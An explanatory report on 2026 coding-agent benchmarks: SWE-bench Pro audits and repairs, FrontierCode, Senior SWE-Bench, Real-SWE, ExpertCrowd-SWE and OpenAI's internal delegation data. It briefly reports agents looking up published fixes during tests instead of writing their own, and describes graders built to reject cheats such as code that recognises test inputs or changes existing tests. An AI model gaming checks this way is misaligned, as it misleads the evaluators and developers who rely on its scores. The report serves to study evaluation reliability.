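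On 8 July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. In one review of the flagged tasks, agents that could run the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five software engineers judged each task.

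The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's public set, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low. Aggarwal and Hu later flagged 35% of the public tasks for overly strict tests alone, but they could not measure how often their method wrongly flags SWE-bench Pro tasks.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups, which affect scores differently:

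- **Overly strict tests** reject correct solutions and lower scores.
- **Underspecified instructions** leave out something that the tests require, which also lowers scores.
- **Misleading instructions** point an agent towards the wrong behaviour. In a task from the book catalogue Open Library, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions call for one space and the test requires two.
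- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature. They let incomplete solutions pass and so raise scores.

The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. This was the largest disagreement between the two groups.

Subtracting 30% from the maximum score to account for broken tasks would be a mistake, because models can still pass some of them. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all of those failures were among the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken, the model would still have passed the other 105. About 69 of those passes could be due to low-coverage tests, which leaves at least 36 tasks that the model passed despite some other fault.

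OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. It did not name a replacement, but called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that settled the details. Both audits suggest that such tests are poorly suited to grading someone who was not part of that discussion.

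### Two outside audits with different emphases

Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, had already checked SWE-bench Pro in May. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A judge model decided whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, while the rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

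By the formula given earlier for the errors of web judges, these two error rates would raise the score of a system that truly solves less than 26% of the tasks and lower the score of one that solves more. A system that truly solves 10% would score about 15%, and one that solves 60% would score about 49%. Faulty tests also shrink the measured gap between good systems and better ones.

Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, and its judge model will have made some mistakes. The 24% also cannot apply to every system, because at that rate even a perfect system would score only 76%, and the best model scored 80.3%.

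In February, the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, an independent reviewer published an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. Weak tests were the most common fault. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, the agent must let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The audit also found unfair tests. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests treat "is not one of" as "is one of", so a correct solution fails.

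Datacurve found many more correct patches rejected than wrong ones accepted, while the February audit mostly found weak tests. Both can be right, because the February reviewer looked for requirements that no test checks, and a weak test doesn't distort scores if agents write complete solutions. Datacurve measured what happened to actual patches, which is more relevant to the accuracy of a score. However, its sample was only 30 tasks, and weak tests would matter more for an agent that tends to leave work unfinished.

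### An audit trail for every score

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish scores only with an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and what remains uncertain. If some tasks are known to be cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for those tasks.

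Ganhotra gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. An audit trail would let the director see how much of that 70% came from sound tasks. At present this is difficult even for specialists, because OpenAI published the results of its two audits without identifying the tasks that failed, so nobody else can remove the 82 faulty tasks and recalculate the scores.

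He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE without disclosing what the test contains or how anyone had checked it.

Under this proposal, a public list of hidden requirements could end up in the training data of later models, which would then pass the strict tests by recalling the list. Benchmark makers could reduce this risk by publishing counts and scores for each group of tasks and restricting access to the details, but outsiders would then have less to check.

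SWE-bench Pro's makers had already released some of this information in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that automated audits had reported. If an engineer changed a task's instructions, the change was accepted only after a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, solved the task from the new text.

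| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | Lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | Lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions reveal the solution or the tests | Raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

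In all, 66% of the tasks needed repair or removal. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate of 30% because it includes repairs to grading software. Most of those repairs were technical changes, such as running fewer irrelevant tests, and many may not have altered any result. The four categories that concern instructions and tests contain 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two groups may not have identified the same tasks.

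One repaired task, for the security scanner Vuls, involves listing the applications on a Mac. When the scanner could not read an application's name, agents reported it as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". No system had solved the task before the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems in the comparison solved it afterward.

On the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). The weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Dan and colleagues argue that the benchmark is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for detecting when a new version of a product is worse than the previous one. They also selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but these tasks do not reliably separate the four best systems either.

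Some agents had obtained published fixes during earlier tests instead of writing their own, and the new version restricts what agents can look up. Models could still have seen the public fixes in training, since the fixes are older than the models tested. Claude Opus 5's 99.4% is good evidence that the repaired tasks are solvable, but weaker evidence that it could solve equally large tasks in code it has never seen. The held-out and commercial sets could provide stronger evidence of that if their tests are checked as carefully as the public ones.

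## Tests built to resemble a developer's job, mid to late 2026

Claude Opus 5 solves nearly every repaired task in SWE-bench Pro, but agents score much lower on several benchmarks released since June 2026. These newer benchmarks are meant to avoid the faulty tests and leaked answers of the SWE-bench family, and to include parts of a developer's job that SWE-bench leaves out, such as satisfying a maintainer or interpreting a vague request. Scores are lower partly because the tasks are harder and partly because success is defined more strictly.

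### Approval by a maintainer

METR's maintainers reviewed finished patches by hand, which is too slow for routine testing. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write their requirements in advance for a benchmark called FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

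Some requirements are "blockers", meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch without them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all requirements it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. FrontierCode adds several other kinds of check:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they can detect the problem.
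- The patch must stay within limits on which files it changes and how many lines it adds.
- A language model judges whether the code follows the project's conventions.
- For open-ended tasks, another language model adjusts the maintainer's tests to fit details of the patch, such as the name of a new function.

The last method addresses the fault that OpenAI found in the Pylint task.

One FrontierCode task requires a function called `LOG_WARNING` to print every warning in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this fault a blocker, so the patch scored zero. In an ordinary review, the agent could have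 fixed it after one comment.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June, but its score depended heavily on the set of tasks. It scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. If the same settings produced all three scores, it must have averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and about 87% on the easiest 50. An advertiser could therefore make the same agent look barely competent or quite reliable by choosing which tasks to report.

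Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode misclassifies far fewer patches than SWE-bench Pro does. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Devin among the scaffolds on the leaderboard. METR's study had to allow for disagreement between maintainers, and a written list of requirements does not remove it, so a different maintainer might have accepted the `LOG_WARNING` patch.

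Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Version 1.1 gives a zero to agents that look up solutions online, and the public leaderboard now shows version 2.0. The June scores are not directly comparable with later ones.

### Loosely worded requests

*Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), also released in June, focuses on how developers phrase their requests. It comes from Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. For comparison, Snorkel reproduces a SWE-bench Pro task about adding Google Books as a source for the Open Library catalogue. The task's instructions are about 6,000 characters long and name about 39 functions, files and other pieces of code. Snorkel's example of a realistic request is a 639-character chat message that names none.

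Senior SWE-Bench also includes bugs that an agent cannot find just by reading the code. The agent gets a user's description of the problem and may have to start the program, read its logs or measure its speed.

Short requests make grading harder because agents can satisfy them with quite different designs, which a fixed test may wrongly reject. Snorkel's solution is a "validation agent", which writes tests after it has seen the patch:

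1. An expert prepares a recipe that describes the behaviour to check.
2. The agent under test submits its patch.
3. The validation agent uses the recipe to write tests that fit the patch.
4. The tests run on the patched program.

For the Google Books feature, a recipe might tell the validation agent to look up a book that Amazon does not list and check that the book's details reach the import queue. The agent would find the function that performs the lookup in each patch and call it by whatever name the patch uses. The test code would then vary between patches while checking the same requirement.

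This flexibility could introduce new errors, since the validation agent might misread a recipe, write a test that is too easy, or test the same patch differently in another run. Snorkel limits the risk by having experts write the recipes and by also running fixed tests. FrontierCode's method leaves less to the model because it starts from a maintainer's complete test and changes only the details that do not fit.

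Snorkel's main score counts "tasteful solves". To qualify, a patch must pass both the fixed tests and the validation agent's tests, earn more than half marks on a rubric, avoid excessive bloat, and score above 2 out of 5 both for following the project's practices and for relative taste. Claude Opus 4.8 met all these conditions on 24.0% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and GPT-5.5 on 16.0%. Because a patch fails if it misses any one condition, the remaining 76% of Claude Opus 4.8's results may include many patches that work but are clumsy, and how many would matter to someone who needs a quick internal tool.

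### Very long tasks

SWE-Marathon and FrontierSWE address the shortage of long tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) describes FrontierSWE as a small number of very large, open-ended problems with partial credit. Partial credit suits such problems because pass-or-fail scoring would give an agent that finished nine-tenths of a week's work the same score as one that did nothing. However, having so few problems gives the results a wide margin of error, however long each one takes.

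### Private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) uses code the company licensed from other businesses. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet, so a model is much less likely to have seen them in training than to have seen a fix to Django. The codebases include an event-planning app with more than 200,000 users and a consumer finance service.

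In one task, a billing system is about to reopen, but its invoices leave out tax. Some businesses on the system set their own tax rate, others need a rate based on the buyer's address, and others collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The agent has to get rates from a simulated tax service, add them to the invoices and report each sale to the service once the customer has paid. If the service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. The request describes these rules in one long paragraph, and the agent has to find out how the existing code represents them.

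Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and scaffold, usually pairing a model with its developer's own coding product. Each combination attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best, succeeding in 38.8% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex came last with 16.2%.

Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's score is based on 31 successes in 80 attempts, but eight attempts at the tax task are much weaker evidence about other work than one attempt at each of eight tasks. The score's margin of error is probably between about 11 points, which assumes all 80 attempts were independent, and about 30 points, which assumes the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task. The benchmark is good evidence that current agents often fail at this kind of work, but it is not a reliable way to tell which agent is best.

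### One hundred tasks by expert engineers

ExpertCrowd-SWE, from November, has ten times as many tasks as Real-SWE and a more detailed grading system. Its maker, Toptal, runs a network of freelance engineers, 17 of whom wrote the final 100 tasks. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. For 98 of the tasks, an engineer proposed a new change to a public project and implemented it privately, so the project's code may be in models' training data, but the solution should not be. Toptal has published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

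A typical request is 148 words long, and a typical reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 lines in the original SWE-bench. Task writers could make a task hard by, for example, requiring a change that was consistent across several parts of a program or that followed an unwritten convention visible in the existing code, but not by withholding information.

Each task has a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. Nearly all of them are automatic tests of what the program does. A language model judges some criteria in ten tasks, and these carry less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight. If w_i is the weight of criterion i and c_i is the patch's result on it, from 0 to 1, then

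score = Σ w_i c_i,

subject to two rules:

- If the patch fails a blocker, its score cannot exceed a cap set by the author.
- If the patch fails a "gate", its score is zero. Fourteen tasks have gates, such as a rule against changing the project's existing tests.

If the cap is 0.60, a patch that scores 0.85 on the criteria but fails a blocker receives 0.60, while one that scores 0.45 and fails the same blocker stays at 0.45. FrontierCode would give both patches zero.

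Vrdoljak and colleagues also tested the graders before using them on agents. Every grader had to give the reference solution full marks, and give zero both to the untouched project and to a change that only added a comment. Nearly half of the tasks had further control patches:

| Control patch | What the grader had to do | Tasks with this control |
|---|---|---|
| A different but valid solution | Accept it | 35 |
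| A cheat, such as code that recognises the test inputs | Reject it | 30 |
| A lazy or empty solution | Give it a low score | 42 |

These controls target the faults that auditors found in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. But 65 tasks had no alternative solution to show that the grader accepts more than one approach. All seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on a task about exporting hardware designs from a compiler. The task may be very hard, or its grader may reject reasonable solutions. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check the graders against agents' actual patches.

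### Scores over five runs

Seven models attempted each task five times in October. The table shows the average score with its margin of error, followed by three measures of complete success:

| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% ± 4.7 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% ± 5.5 | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
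| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% ± 3.7 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% ± 4.3 | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% ± 3.3 | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% ± 3.7 | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% ± 3.5 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The first column shows the share of available credit earned, which a buyer could easily misread as a pass rate. Claude Opus 5.5 earned about two-thirds of the credit, but its patch met every requirement in only about a quarter of its runs. The usefulness of the other patches depends on what is wrong with them. One that omits a test may need ten minutes of work, while one with the wrong design may need replacing.

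On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 still solved at least 27 of those 80 at least once, since it earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks overall, but it often failed to repeat a success. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on fewer tasks than Claude Opus 5.5, but did so in all five runs on more tasks. It would therefore suit a developer who wants to rely on a single attempt, while Claude Opus 5.5 would suit one who can run several attempts and recognise the best.

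The 3.6-point difference between the two leaders is not statistically significant. It also depends on a choice by Vrdoljak and colleagues to discard and repeat runs that hit a limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5. Counting each of those runs as an additional attempt with a score of zero would lower Opus 5.5's average to about 64%, almost level with GPT-6 Astra. Zero may be too low a score for an unfinished patch, but a developer whose agent ran out of steps would not have had a complete patch either.

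Blockers and gates lowered the scores of about one run in ten. In a task for Asynq, a Go library that manages queues of background jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Without blockers and gates, Claude Opus 5.5's overall score would have been 3.7 points higher, and the models would have ranked in the same order.

Toptal chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, which leaves room to measure improvement. The scores would be higher if Toptal had kept more easy tasks, so they do not estimate how often an agent would succeed on an engineer's ordinary requests.

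### Why two rankings differ

Four models appear in both ExpertCrowd-SWE and Real-SWE:

| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE score | ExpertCrowd-SWE runs with full credit | Real-SWE successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 33.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 23.8% |

The order is the same except that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 swap places. Partial credit cannot explain the swap, because GPT-6 Astra also has far more full-credit runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

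Real-SWE has so few tasks that chance could explain why Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra swap places between the two benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 leads on Real-SWE by four successes out of 80, or five points. Even if all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on that lead would be about 15 points, so GPT-6 Astra could really be ten points better on such tasks. GPT-6 Astra's lead on ExpertCrowd-SWE is much more certain, at 17.2 points with a 95% interval from 11.8 to 22.1.

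The scaffolds could also have contributed. In Real-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the coding products their developers build for them. ExpertCrowd-SWE ran every model in software from the evaluation company HUD, with its provider's usual tools but without its provider's coding product. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that part of any gap could come from the tools. Claude Fable 5.1 may benefit more from Claude Code than GPT-6 Astra does from Codex.

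The tasks also differ. Real-SWE's involve billing rules and simulated business services, which have little in common with changes to compilers and databases. A model could be better at one kind of work and worse at the other. Separating these causes would require running both models in both scaffolds on many more company tasks. Until then, the two rankings do not really contradict each other.

ExpertCrowd-SWE's results differ more clearly from those of Datacurve's DeepSWE. Four models that score within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE are spread across 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is in the leading group on DeepSWE but sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Vrdoljak and colleagues think their task design and partial credit separate models better, though they caution that the two benchmarks also use different scaffolds and tasks. The spread alone does not show which ranking would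 better predict a developer's experience.

### Work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Another approach is to measure agents on work that people have actually given them. OpenAI, which sells Codex, did this with its own research staff in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

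| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied more with the type of work than with the length of the task. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

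OpenAI graded these tasks with an "agentic classifier" rather than hidden tests. This AI system examined the records and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI had described the method in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and left out those where the classifier was unsure. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. The November comparison used an updated method, so its figures should not be added to September's.

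Leaving out uncertain cases probably favours work with a clear result, such as a program that either runs or crashes. It is harder to tell whether an agent's analysis of an experiment was sound, and a classifier can make the same mistakes as the judge models that graded web navigation.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and never improve. If routine tasks rose from 26% of delegated work in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%. That is an extreme shift, but researchers do learn which tasks are worth delegating. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise attributes the rise to better models, better delegation or both.

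Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by human time corrects for length, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers gave older agents their easiest work and newer ones harder problems, the true improvement would be larger than the table shows. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would avoid both problems, but it would no longer measure what researchers currently need.

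Like the developers in METR's first trial, a researcher has to instruct an agent and check its work. If this takes 20 minutes on a three-hour task, and the researcher does the whole task themselves whenever the agent fails, the task will take an average of 117 minutes at a 46% success rate, 155 minutes at 25% and 58 minutes at 79%.

Agents also succeed more often when people help them. Between roughly February and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Benchmarks such as ExpertCrowd-SWE do not allow for this, so they may underestimate what an agent and an attentive developer can do together.

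Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compares estimates of the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from METR's benchmark gives 26.7 hours for 1 September, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. This implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes.

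The contrast supports his point that real work is less orderly than benchmark tasks, but a factor of 133 is a poor measure of the difference. Benchmark designers check that each task has a solution, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that cannot be fixed or to use data it has no permission to open. If a fifth of short requests failed for such reasons, no agent, however capable, could exceed 80% on tasks of any length. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation.

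### Whether agent teams have taken these tests

None of these benchmarks has published a comparison between an agent team and a single agent. ExpertCrowd-SWE ran each model in one loop, and the leading Senior SWE-Bench scores come from mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. FrontierCode and Real-SWE include commercial products, such as Claude Code, that can start helper agents, but the published scores do not show whether any of them did so.

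ExpertCrowd-SWE would be a more informative test of teams than SWE-bench Verified. The best single agent earns full credit in only about a quarter of its runs, so a team has plenty of room to improve, and 471 changed lines provide enough work for a second coder. But the lines form one connected change, usually across three to seven files, so two coders could make the kind of incompatible assumptions that CooperBench found.

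Teams of agents probably do some of the work that OpenAI delegates. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of the company's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI's September version of this measure counted agents that other agents had started as well as those a person had started directly. The published success rates do not separate these two kinds, and agents running at the same time may be working on unrelated tasks.
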